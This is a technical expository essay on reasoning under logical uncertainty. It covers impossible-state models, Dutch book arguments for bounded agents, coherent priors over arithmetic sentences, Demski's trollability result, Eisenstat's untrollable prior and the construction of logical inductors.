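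*Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2020) starts with bets on statements. It discusses a 1983 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They found that 85% of subjects thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Suppose one of these subjects gives "feminist" a probability of 3/4, "feminist bank teller" 1/2 and "bank teller" 1/4.

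Three states with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 can represent these judgements. "Feminist" is true in the first two, "bank teller" in the second, and "feminist bank teller" in the second and third. The third state is impossible, because in it Linda is a feminist bank teller but not a bank teller. One can also keep the logic correct and give up the probability axioms, so that the event in which Linda is a bank teller is less likely than the part of it in which she is a feminist bank teller.

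Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that both kinds of model can represent any agent that values bets on logically equivalent statements equally. The agent with the jar values such bets differently, so we can only represent its mistake as a failure of logic, because distorting the likelihoods of events cannot give a single event two likelihoods.

### Can impossible states explain anything?

The main objection to impossible states is that they can fit almost any behaviour. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove a version of this themselves. Suppose an agent handles known chances in the standard way, and values no bet above one that always pays or below one that never pays. If nothing restricts which statements can be true together, some set of states will fit whatever values the agent gives to individual statements. The proof essentially constructs a separate set of states for each statement, so the model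 does not restrict how the value of one bet relates to the value of another.

Lipman avoids a similar result by requiring that the possible states in which the agent's information is true have positive probability. Without this rule, impossible states could have all the probability, and nearly any preferences would fit. Even with it, impossible states can account for behaviour unrelated to missed consequences. Savage's sure-thing principle requires that a preference between two acts not depend on what happens in states where they give the same result. Lipman shows that an agent that recognizes every logical equivalence but violates this principle can still count, under weak conditions, as maximizing expected utility over a larger set of states.

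Lipman answers the charge that impossible states are made up to suit the case by arguing that they are no more arbitrary than utilities or probabilities, because all three come from a theorem about preferences. In *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents*, Lipman adds that researchers have proposed many logics for limited reasoners and none is obviously the right one, so it makes sense to infer an agent's logic from its preferences. The theory is still not easy to test, and Lipman concedes that nobody may be able to observe enough of an agent's preferences under different information to test it conclusively.

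Piermont and Zuazo-Garin have a stronger reply. They say an agent understands that φ implies ψ if at least one model with ordinary probabilities fits the agent's preferences and makes ψ true wherever φ is true. They prove that such a model exists if and only if the agent does not prefer a bet on φ to a bet on ψ. A theorist can therefore identify a missed implication from a single pair of bets, without deciding which impossible states the agent has in mind.

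Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's method can also help distinguish bad logic from a misunderstanding of the rules. They prove that if an agent never misses a purely logical implication, its bets determine the largest part of the rules that it understands. In an experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa, a subject and two computers voted on whether a ball was red or blue, and the subject won $2 if the majority was right. The computers could see the ball. They always voted red if it was red, and voted either way if it was blue. The subject's vote could therefore matter only if the ball was blue, but after 40 rounds, 80% of subjects still voted red more than 15% of the time. These subjects may have reasoned correctly but not understood that the rules made their vote decisive only if the ball was blue.

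### Coherence relative to what the agent has worked out

These theories describe an agent that misses consequences, but they do not specify what its probabilities should be before it finds a proof. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed applying the probability axioms only to what the agent knows. The agent has to be certain of a logical truth only if it knows that the statement is logically true, and has to add the probabilities of two statements only if it knows that they exclude each other. The agent with the jar has not done the algebra, so it may keep its two prices.

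Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 that an agent's probabilities need to be coherent only over a limited set of sentences, given the connections the agent can establish within that set. If the set contains the two claims about n but not the equation n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1, the claims may have different probabilities, but they must have the same probability once the set contains every step of the proof.

Demski has examined what Dutch books can show in this situation if the bookie knows no more logic than the agent. The agent runs a program that searches sets of sentences for contradictions, and the bookie sees the same results. Demski calls the agent's prices relatively coherent if they meet three conditions:

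- Every price is between 0 and $1.
- If the search has found a contradiction in "not φ", the price of φ is $1.
- If the search has found that φ contradicts ψ, the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their prices.

An agent that breaks one of these rules can lose money to a bookie who has no secret knowledge. For the jar, the prices of 50 and 12.5 cents are safe at first. A bookie who knew the algebra could make a sure 37.5 cents by selling the agent the first ticket and buying the second, but this bookie does not know that the payments will cancel out. But once the search finds that "n is odd" contradicts "the remainder is not 1", an agent that prices "the remainder is not 1" at 87.5 cents would have to price "n is odd or the remainder is not 1" at $1.375, which is above the limit.

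Relatively coherent prices do not always exist. For example, none exist if the search finds contradictions in both φ and "not φ". This never happens in a consistent system of mathematics, where the prices of a logically omniscient agent would meet all three conditions, but the aim was to do without omniscience. Demski leaves open which sets of search results allow relatively coherent prices in general.

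The conditions are also too weak to prevent every Dutch book. Demski notes that they only use contradictions in sets of one or two sentences, but the search may find three sentences that cannot all be true even though any two of them can. If the agent prices each of the three at 90 cents, the bookie can sell it all three tickets for $2.70 and pay out at most $2. To prevent this, the agent's prices must be an average over all the assignments of true or false to its sentences that it has not yet ruled out. The four states in the table for the jar are these assignments, so an agent with limited knowledge has a reason to include impossible states until it can rule them out.

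Demski also considers how prices should change as the search continues. Suppose φ costs 40 cents, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that another hour of searching will find a contradiction in it. The price falls to 0 if the search finds one, so it should rise to 50 cents if the search doesn't, which keeps the average at 40. To enforce this rule, the bookie must be able to offer bets on what the search will find and learn enough to settle them. Demski concedes that this gives the bookie more power than the original argument allowed. It is also unclear when prices can satisfy both this rule and relative coherence. Demski tried to construct such prices and found the task more complicated than expected.

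### Bets without a settlement

Dutch book arguments assume that every bet eventually has a result. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, points out that a bet on a mathematical statement has no defined outcome if the statement has neither a proof nor a refutation. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms contains such statements if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs.

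Suppose a ticket pays only when someone proves the statement on it, and that φ and ψ are incompatible. A proof of either one also proves "φ or ψ", but someone may prove "φ or ψ" without proving either one. So the price of "φ or ψ" must be at least the sum of the prices of φ and ψ, but it need not equal that sum.

If tickets on φ and ψ cost 40 cents each and a ticket on "φ or ψ" costs 70, the bookie can still make a sure profit with the same trades as in Schick's example. Whenever the bookie has to pay a dollar on φ or ψ, the ticket on "φ or ψ" pays the bookie a dollar.

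If "φ or ψ" costs 90 cents instead, the bookie would have to sell that ticket and buy the other two for 80. But if someone proves only "φ or ψ", the bookie owes a dollar and collects nothing. The agent is therefore not certain to lose, and the Dutch book argument establishes only that

P(φ) + P(ψ) ≤ P(φ or ψ).

Demski calls such beliefs sub-additive, though Cozic and most mathematicians use that word for the opposite inequality. An agent could give an unsettled conjecture a probability of 0.3 and its negation 0.2, yet be certain that "the conjecture is true or it is not". The argument removes one reason for requiring priors that are coherent over all of arithmetic, but it is not an objection to them, because ordinary coherent beliefs also satisfy the inequality.

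The philosopher Brian Weatherson keeps the addition rule but replaces classical logic with intuitionistic logic, where a proof of "φ or ψ" must prove φ or prove ψ. A ticket on "φ or ψ" therefore pays only if the ticket on φ or the ticket on ψ does, and both halves of the Dutch book argument work again. The agent can still give the conjecture probability 0.3 and its negation 0.2, but addition then requires it to give "the conjecture is true or it is not" probability 0.5. It can do so because this statement is no longer a law of logic.

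Intuitionistic probability does not help with the millionth digit of π. A computation can determine whether the digit is a 7, so even intuitionistic arithmetic proves either that it is a 7 or that it is not. Weatherson's argument assumes that the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs in intuitionistic logic, so the price of a ticket on a 7 must again be either $0 or $1.

MacFie avoids unsettled bets by considering only questions that a computation can answer. For a single question, the best price is the correct answer, so MacFie evaluates methods that price a whole class of questions with limited computing power. One can score a method by the average squared difference between its prices and the truth. If a tenth of the digits in some range are 7s, a method that always answers 0.1 has an average error of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while one that always answers 0.8 has an average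 error of 0.58. Relative coherence allows either answer for a digit that nobody has calculated. But a bookie who sold the agent a ticket on every digit at 80 cents would make about 70 cents per ticket without calculating any digits in advance, and a logical inductor must avoid this kind of steady loss.

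## Priors over mathematical sentences

An agent that is unsure about mathematics needs probabilities for sentences it has neither proved nor refuted. Researchers have proposed several priors that cover every sentence of arithmetic, much as Solomonoff's mixture covers every computable environment. A fully coherent prior of this kind suits only an agent that has already found every proof, but it can serve as a target that a limited agent's beliefs approach as the agent computes.

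### Weighing complete theories

Take the language of arithmetic, whose sentences can state that some number or every number has a property, and the usual axioms, known as Peano arithmetic. A coherent logical prior is a function P that is never negative and meets two conditions:

- P(φ) = 1 if the axioms prove φ.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) if the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true.

Equivalently, a coherent logical prior is a probability distribution over complete consistent theories. Each such theory includes the axioms, contains either φ or "not φ" for every sentence φ, and has no contradictions. P(φ) is the probability assigned to the set of theories that contain φ.

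All complete consistent theories that extend the axioms give the same millionth digit of π, because the axioms settle it. The theories differ only on sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and the probability of such a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain it.

No program can compute such a prior, even roughly. Suppose a program could estimate P(φ) to within 1/4 for any φ. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program e and estimates the probability of the sentence "e outputs 0 when it reads its own text". D outputs 1 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

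Suppose D reads its own text. If it outputs 0, the axioms prove the sentence "D outputs 0 on its own text", because they are strong enough to check any finite computation. The sentence then has probability 1, so the estimate is at least 3/4 and D should have output 1. If D outputs 1, the axioms refute the sentence, so the estimate is at most 1/4 and D should have output 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the estimating program cannot exist. The argument also shows that no program that always gives an answer can put every provable sentence in one group and every refutable sentence in another.

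### Drawing a theory at random

In 2012, Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, described a way to build a coherent logical prior from random sentences. For arithmetic, the process starts with the axioms and repeats two steps forever:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with the axioms and everything kept so far. Otherwise, discard it.

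The prior probability of φ is the chance that the process ever keeps φ. In Jeremy Hahn's restatement, the chance of drawing a sentence is proportional to 2^(−length).

A toy language with four sentences about an unspecified number n shows how this works. Let A be "n is a multiple of 4" and B be "n is even". The other two sentences are "not A" and "not B", and the only axiom is that A implies B. If A and B have length 1 and their negations have length 2, then A and B each have a 1/3 chance of being drawn, and their negations each have a 1/6 chance.

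Suppose the process draws B first. It will later keep either A or "not A", and it is twice as likely to draw A before "not A" as the reverse. The probability of starting with B and ending with both A and B is therefore 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. If the process draws A first, it can never keep "not B", so it always ends with A and B. The table gives the probability of each first draw combined with each final theory.

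| First draw | A and B | B and not A | Not A and not B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Not A | 0 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| Not B | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Total | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |

The prior probability of A is 5/9 and that of B is 5/9 + 2/9 = 7/9. B is more probable than A, as it should be, since A implies B. These numbers also depend on the language. If "n is odd" were a sentence of length 1, the probability that n is even would fall from 7/9 to 9/14. Solomonoff's mixture depends on the choice of universal machine in a similar way.

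Demski proves that the prior is coherent for the full language as well. The process never keeps a refutable sentence. A provable sentence never contradicts the sentences already kept, so the process is certain to draw and keep it eventually. If the process has kept φ, and φ implies ψ, it will reject anything that contradicts ψ, so it will eventually keep ψ too.

A program cannot run this process exactly, because it cannot always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation builds many random theories, stopping each one when it reaches φ or "not φ". After adding a random sentence to a theory, the program searches for a contradiction for a limited time and removes the sentence if it finds one. The time limit rises with each new theory. Every contradiction has a proof of finite length, so undetected contradictions become rarer, and the share of theories that contain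 φ converges to P(φ).

This convergence restricts only the final value, so an approximation could give almost any probability to a claim about a digit of π until it calculates the digit. Demski suggests that when a sentence's proof is too long to find, the approximation will treat the sentence much like an unprovable one and set its probability by how well it fits the evidence, but does not make this precise.

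It is also unclear how well such a prior would handle empirical uncertainty. One can write a sequence of observed bits as a sentence and use the prior to predict the next bit. Demski conjectures that the prior would need at most a constant multiple of the evidence needed by a mixture of programs that can print the bits in any order. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a later version that draws programs instead of single sentences. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* sketches an argument, with an acknowledged gap, that this version lacks the good properties of Solomonoff's prior on empirical problems, although it might seem to combine that prior with Demski's.

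### Learning general laws

Suppose an agent checks that 0 has property F, then that 1 has it, and so on. Demski concedes that under the random-theory prior, the agent's probability that every number has F does not approach 1, even though it would be natural for the agent to become more confident of this with each number it checks.

The reason is that "some number lacks F" can be consistent with all of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. A proof of a contradiction can use only finitely many of these instances, and the exception could always be a number after those. Some complete consistent theories therefore contain every instance of a law along with the claim that the law has an exception. They describe structures with extra "non-standard" numbers that come after all the ordinary ones. However many instances the agent has checked, the random process may still draw the sentence "some number lacks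 F".

In 1964 Haim Gaifman introduced a condition that excludes such theories:

P(some number has F) = lim P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)),

where the limit is for n going to infinity. Equivalently, the probability that every number has F is the limit of the probability that the numbers from 0 to n all have it.

To see what this achieves, suppose a law has a prior probability of 0.1. The law implies its instances, so its probability after the agent has checked the numbers from 0 to n is

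0.1 / P(F(0) and … and F(n)).

Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls to 0.1 and the law's probability rises to 1. If the denominator fell only to 0.4, the law's probability would never exceed 1/4. The law's prior probability must also be above zero, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) turn this into a general theorem in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. They use higher-order logic, which can also express claims about all properties or functions. A separating model is roughly a structure in which any exception to a general law has a name in the language. A prior meets their Cournot condition if it gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some separating model. They prove that a prior can learn every general law that has a separating model if and only if it meets both the Gaifman and Cournot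 conditions.

They also construct such a prior by listing all the sentences that have a separating model, choosing one such model for each, and giving the i-th model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. This proves that a suitable prior exists but does not give a way to compute one, since no program can decide which sentences have a model.

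The Gaifman condition can prevent a prior from giving every consistent sentence a positive probability. Suppose a language has a name for only one object, a, and consider the sentence "a is white and some object is not white". This sentence is consistent, because there may be a second object without a name. But its only expressible instance is "a is white and a is not white", which has probability zero. The Gaifman condition therefore requires the whole sentence to have probability zero.

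### The Gaifman condition and Tarski's theorem

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that only one coherent logical prior for arithmetic satisfies the Gaifman condition, and that this prior gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false sentence probability 0.

The proof starts with a property F that a program can check for any given number. If some number has F, the axioms prove that it does, so "some number has F" has probability 1. If no number has F, the axioms refute F(0), F(1) and so on, so the limit in the Gaifman condition is 0 and the sentence has probability 0. The prior therefore assigns the correct probability to every sentence of this form and to its negation, which states that every number lacks F. The same reasoning then applies to "for some x, R(x, y) holds for every y", because the prior already assigns the correct probability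 to each instance. Repeating the argument extends the result to sentences of any complexity, including those that the axioms cannot settle.

An agent with this prior can be unsure only about things other than arithmetic. Gaifman and Marc Snir used the condition this way in 1982. They added empirical terms, such as "swan number n is white", to the language of arithmetic and considered only models in which the numbers are the ordinary numbers. A Gaifman–Snir probability gives 1 to every sentence that is true in all these models, and adds up over sentences that are never true together. Mercier and colleagues point out that the Gaifman condition then follows. Since every number has a name, "some swan is not white" is true exactly when one of its instances is.

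The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted this kind of theory to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that are accessible, ideally computable. Mercier and colleagues show that Gaifman–Snir probabilities are far from accessible, because no formula of arithmetic can define them.

Their proof relies on Tarski's theorem that no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth. Every sentence has a code number. Suppose a formula True(x) held of exactly the code numbers of true arithmetical sentences. A standard technique due to Gödel would then yield a sentence L that is true if and only if True(x) does not hold of L's code number. L would be true if and only if it was false, so no such formula exists.

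No arithmetical formula can define a Gaifman–Snir probability P, even by specifying for each sentence φ and each n a fraction within 2^(−n) of P(φ). Every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1, and every false one has probability 0 because its negation is true. If such a formula existed, the condition "for every n, the n-th fraction for φ is within 2^(−n) of 1" would therefore define the set of true sentences of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Anything that a program can compute, or approach through a series of guesses, has an arithmetical definition, so no program can compute or approach P in this way.

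Gaifman and Snir knew of this problem, so they called a probability definable if arithmetic can define its values for simple empirical sentences, such as "swan 1 is white and swan 2 is not". These values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that the definable part then leaves out the arithmetic that was supposed to make the language rich. For example, it does not cover the hypothesis "every prime-numbered swan is white".

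### A partial version of the condition

An agent might settle for learning only the simplest kind of law, the Π1 sentences. A Π1 sentence has the form "every number has F", where a program can check F for each number. One example is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a program can check R. An example is the claim that beyond every number there is a prime p for which p + 2 is also prime.

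At a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Demski found a problem with learning all the true Π1 sentences. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), an agent that becomes certain of them and meets some plausible coherence conditions must end up assigning arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

Suppose a program assigns probability P_t(φ) to each sentence φ at time t, and these values converge to a coherent P(φ). If P(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ, then for every ε > 0 there is a true Π2 sentence ψ with P(ψ) ≤ ε.

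A sentence about the agent's own probabilities illustrates why. Let ψ be the sentence "for every time s there is a later time t at which P_t(ψ) < ε". (Gödel's technique allows a sentence to refer to itself like this.)

Suppose ψ is false. Then there is some time s after which P_t(ψ) never falls below ε. This is a true Π1 sentence, so the agent's probability for it converges to 1. The sentence contradicts ψ, so P_t(ψ) must converge to 0, which is impossible if it never falls below ε after s. So ψ is true, which means that P_t(ψ) is below ε infinitely often and its limit is at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent ends up at least 99% sure that a true sentence is false.

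Demski's random-theory prior avoids this result only because it does not become certain of every true Π1 sentence. An agent whose probabilities converge must therefore either remain uncertain of some true Π1 sentences, however many instances it checks, or be badly wrong about some more complex sentences.

### Using provability instead of truth

In response to their negative result, Mercier and colleagues drop both the Gaifman condition and the assumption that every model has the same numbers. They require only that a prior give probability 1 to whatever the axioms prove, and that the probability of "A or B" be the sum of the probabilities of A and B when the axioms prove that A and B exclude each other. These are the two conditions for a coherent logical prior, applied to a language that may also contain empirical terms.

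Some priors of this kind can be defined in arithmetic. One construction starts from the axioms and goes through a list of all sentences in order, adding each sentence unless the theory so far refutes it, in which case it adds the negation. The result is a complete consistent theory, and the prior assigns probability 1 to every sentence in it and 0 to the rest.

An agent with this prior cannot learn, because no evidence can change a probability of 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore repeat the construction from several starting points and average the results. For example, one theory could start with "swan 1 is white" and another with "swan 1 is not white", with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. An agent with the averaged prior can learn from seeing the first swan.

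Like some reflective oracles, the resulting priors are limit computable (Δ2). A program can approximate one by accepting each sentence until it finds a refutation, then revising that choice and any later choices that depended on it.

Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent logical prior is simpler than this. The next simplest kinds would be priors that a program could approximate from below (Σ1), giving lower bounds on each probability, or from above (Π1), giving upper bounds. But P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ), so rising estimates for "not φ" give falling estimates for φ. A program that could approximate every probability from one side could therefore do so from both and compute P to any accuracy, which is impossible. This argument does not apply to Solomonoff's mixture, which is only a semimeasure.

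Mercier and colleagues think these priors are still not accessible enough. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates improve, whereas this computation has no guarantee of accuracy at any stage. The same objection applies to every coherent logical prior, including Demski's. The remaining option is to weaken coherence. Mercier and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring only that an agent that has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B.

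### Changing a mathematician's mind with true theorems

A program can compute a prior that obeys the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" but treats "every number has F" as a unit with no internal structure. An agent with this prior doesn't know the theorems of arithmetic in advance. It could learn them from a theorem prover and update on each one by Bayes' rule.

Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone who chooses which theorems to prove can manipulate such an agent without telling it anything false. The simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes the agent gives no theorem a probability of zero. Let x be any sentence the agent is unsure about. The manipulator, or troll, first looks for a theorem t whose probability given x is at most 1/2. Such a theorem must exist. Otherwise, given x, every theorem would have a probability above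 1/2 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2, so the agent's prior would separate the two groups, which no program can do.

The troll then proves "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is. Suppose x has probability 1/2 and t has probability 1/2 given x. The agent's probabilities before the update are:

- 1/4 for "x and t"
- 1/4 for "x and not t"
- 1/2 for "not x"

The proof rules out "x and not t" and leaves the others in the same proportion, so the probability of x falls to (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3, and the odds on x drop from 1:1 to 1:2. The troll can then find another theorem that the updated agent doubts given x, and halve the odds again. After ten such proofs, the odds are 1:1,024 or lower. Proofs of the form "not x implies t" raise the odds in the same way, so if the axioms do not settle x, the troll can drive the agent's belief in x up and down forever.

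The agent with the jar of marbles had the same problem on a smaller scale, when learning one implication cut its probability for an odd number from 1/2 to 1/5. Doubting a sentence more after learning what it implies can make sense, as in Demski's example of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a proof from the axiom of choice that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. A person who learns of this consequence may reasonably doubt the axiom more. But the troll's theorems are true whether or not x is, so they are no evidence about x.

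The troll can also make the agent almost certain of a sentence that the agent will later see refuted, which is arguably worse than causing erratic beliefs about sentences that can never be settled. Demski's main worry is that an agent could mislead itself without a troll, through the order in which it searches for proofs. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* sketches an argument that the manipulation is fairly easy, even for a troll that lacks the computing power to find theorems that halve the odds.

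In Demski's own version of the theorem, the agent updates on the fact that t is provable, rather than on t, and obeys a provability logic called GLS. Demski later wrote in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* that using GLS to model bounded rationality is highly questionable. Garrabrant's version does not depend on GLS.

### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that prevents this manipulation. It uses the random-theory process again, but checks only whether sentences are consistent by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", so a program can compute the probabilities to any accuracy.

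Eisenstat's main change is to treat the random sequence as the order in which the agent will see proofs. The agent assumes that nature draws sentences from a fixed distribution μ, skips any that contradict earlier ones, and announces the rest. When the agent sees a proof of φ, it updates on "the nth announcement was φ", which is more informative than φ alone.

This removes most of the troll's power. In the agent's model, the chance that nature announces "x implies t" now depends only on μ and the earlier announcements, and not on whether x will turn out to be true. The announcement therefore affects x only by restricting later draws. As long as the announcements have not settled x, the next one could be x itself, with a probability of at least μ(x), or "not x", with a probability of at least μ(not x). So

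μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x),

whatever theorems the troll has proved. If μ(x) is 0.1 and μ(not x) is 0.05, the agent's probability for x stays between 0.1 and 0.95.

The agent's beliefs also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences the agent eventually sees, not on their order. If the agent sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is a coherent logical prior. Logical inductors also become coherent in the limit, but by a different method.

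The protection is weak for most sentences because the values of μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a value of 0.01 or more. If μ halves with each extra symbol, a sentence of 20 symbols has a lower bound of less than one in a million. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* noted in a comment that, for any ε above zero, a troll can still move the probability of all but finitely many sentences back and forth between ε and 1 − ε.

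The bounds that limit how far misleading theorems can move the agent also prevent it from learning general laws. Let x be "every number has F". If the axioms do not settle x, its probability can never rise above 1 − μ(not x), however many instances the agent sees.

Eisenstat's agent also makes two false assumptions about how proofs arrive. It expects nature to settle every sentence eventually, but a theorem prover will never settle some of them, and it assumes that the proofs come in random order even when a troll is choosing the order. The construction also doesn't ensure sensible probabilities before a proof arrives. For example, the agent's initial probability that the millionth digit of π is a 7 depends on how likely μ is to produce various sentences, and it may be far from 1/10.

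## Logical induction and beliefs that improve with computation

Demski's random-theory approximation and Eisenstat's prior can both eventually become coherent, but neither guarantees that an agent will assign a sensible probability to a digit of π before calculating it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposes a criterion for an agent's probabilities before a proof is found. It requires that no trader with limited computing power can exploit those probabilities by betting against the agent, and some programs can meet it.

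### The market and its traders

A deductive process, which is like a slow theorem prover, outputs a finite number of sentences each day. By day n it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The agent's probability for a sentence on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell shares in that sentence. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.

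A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day. These quantities must vary continuously with the prices. A trader is efficient if a program can output its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

Many sentences are undecided on any given day, so the value of a trader's shares is uncertain. A plausible world on day n assigns true or false to every sentence. The assignment must obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and make every sentence revealed by that day true. The trader's plausible worth in that world is the value of its shares there plus its cash, which is negative if it has spent more than it has received. A trader exploits the market if its plausible worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed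 level but has no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the agent prices both φ and "not φ" at 60 cents every day. A trader that sells one share of each every day collects $1.20 per pair. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the trader owes $1 per pair and gains 20 cents. After n days, its net worth is 0.2n dollars in every plausible world, which is never negative and grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market, even if the theorem prover never settles φ.

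If the agent makes this mistake on only five days, the trader gains just a dollar, and the market may still be a logical inductor. Likewise, a bookie who has calculated the millionth digit of π can profit from an agent that prices "the digit is a 7" at 10 cents, but only until the theorem prover proves what the digit is and the agent corrects its price.

The lower limit on a trader's worth excludes profits that depend on unlimited risk. A trader that buys a share in an unsettled sentence for 50 cents every day is worth 0.5n dollars after n days if the sentence is true, but −0.5n dollars if it is false. Its worth has no lower limit, so it does not exploit the market.

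Valuing shares in plausible worlds also handles bets that are never settled. Suppose the theorem prover proves "φ or ψ" but can never prove either part. A trader that has bought ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5. Its shares are now worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so it could exploit an agent that kept offering these prices. If shares paid out only when their sentences were proved, the trader would never collect anything.

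### Building a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable deductive process, a program can compute a logical inductor. The simplest case is a market with only one trader. The program has the trader's strategy for the day, but the trader's orders depend on the prices the program chooses. It chooses them using a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

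This rule is a continuous map from lists of prices to lists of prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost $0, so it cannot make a profit in any world.

For example, suppose the prices of φ and "not φ" are p and q, and the trader sells p + q − 1 shares of each (or buys, if this number is negative). The rule changes p to p − (p + q − 1) = 1 − q, and changes q to 1 − p. The rule leaves the prices unchanged exactly when p + q = 1.

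Strategies must be continuous because some discontinuous ones have no fixed point. A trader that buys a share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise will make a profit in some world, whatever the price is.

The program searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to a fixed point that the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The trader's total gain over all days is then less than $1.

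To protect the market from all efficient traders, the program combines them into a single trader. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, so the list includes every efficient trader. It cancels a listed program's orders for any day on which that program exceeds its limit. The kth trader on the list starts on day k, so only finitely many trade on any day.

One trader's unlimited losses could still hide another's profits, so the program runs each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. If a trader might lose more in a day than it has left in some plausible world, the program scales down all its orders. It halves them, for example, if the trader has $2 left and could lose $4. The version of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b) in the combination. All the versions together can lose at most

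Σ b × 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars,

where the sum runs over all k and b from 1 upwards.

Suppose some efficient trader exploits the market. Its worth never falls below some fixed amount, so a version of it with a large enough budget makes the same trades and also exploits the market. The combined trader receives a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited profit and loses at most $2 in total on all the others, so its own profit is unlimited. But the program chooses prices at which the combined trader gains less than $1 in total. Therefore no efficient trader exploits the market.

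Solomonoff's mixture also combines a weighted list of programs, but each program predicts the observations. A trader can improve the prices without predicting anything, for instance by selling both φ and "not φ" when their prices add up to more than $1.

### What the prices approach

The price of every sentence converges. Suppose instead that the price of φ is below 40 cents on infinitely many days and above 60 cents on infinitely many others. A trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, gaining at least 20 cents each time. It would never hold more than one share, so it would risk at most 40 cents for an unlimited profit.

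This strategy is not continuous, but the trader can make it continuous by buying gradually as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents and selling gradually as it rises from 55 to 60. The limit of one share is essential. A trader that bought 10 shares on the first swing, 100 on the next and 1,000 on the one after that would profit from each completed swing, but its possible losses before it sold would grow without limit.

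A logical inductor's beliefs converge regardless of the order in which the theorem prover proves theorems. Demski's troll therefore cannot drive the inductor's belief in a sentence up and down forever by choosing which theorems to prove.

The limiting prices form a coherent logical prior. If the limiting prices of φ and "not φ" added up to 1.2, for example, a trader could exploit the market by selling both once the prices were close to their limits. Similar arguments establish the other conditions for coherence.

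If the axioms do not refute φ, its limiting price is above zero. If the price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total but buy an unlimited number of shares, and there would always be a plausible world in which every share is worth $1. The same argument, with selling in place of buying, shows that the limiting price is below $1 if the axioms do not prove φ. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

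A logical inductor never becomes certain of a general law that the axioms neither prove nor refute, so it does not satisfy the Gaifman condition. But it becomes confident of limited versions of such laws. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below $1 even in the limit.

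### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

Logical inductors often price sentences accurately long before the theorem prover proves or disproves them. If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this in general. Running the program on a particular input n proves the claim for that input, but this may take much longer than n days. If the price on day n of the claim about input n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the theorem prover to confirm the claim, and then buy the next share that cost less than 95 cents. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than $1 at risk. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy,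 who learns to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after verifying enough of them.

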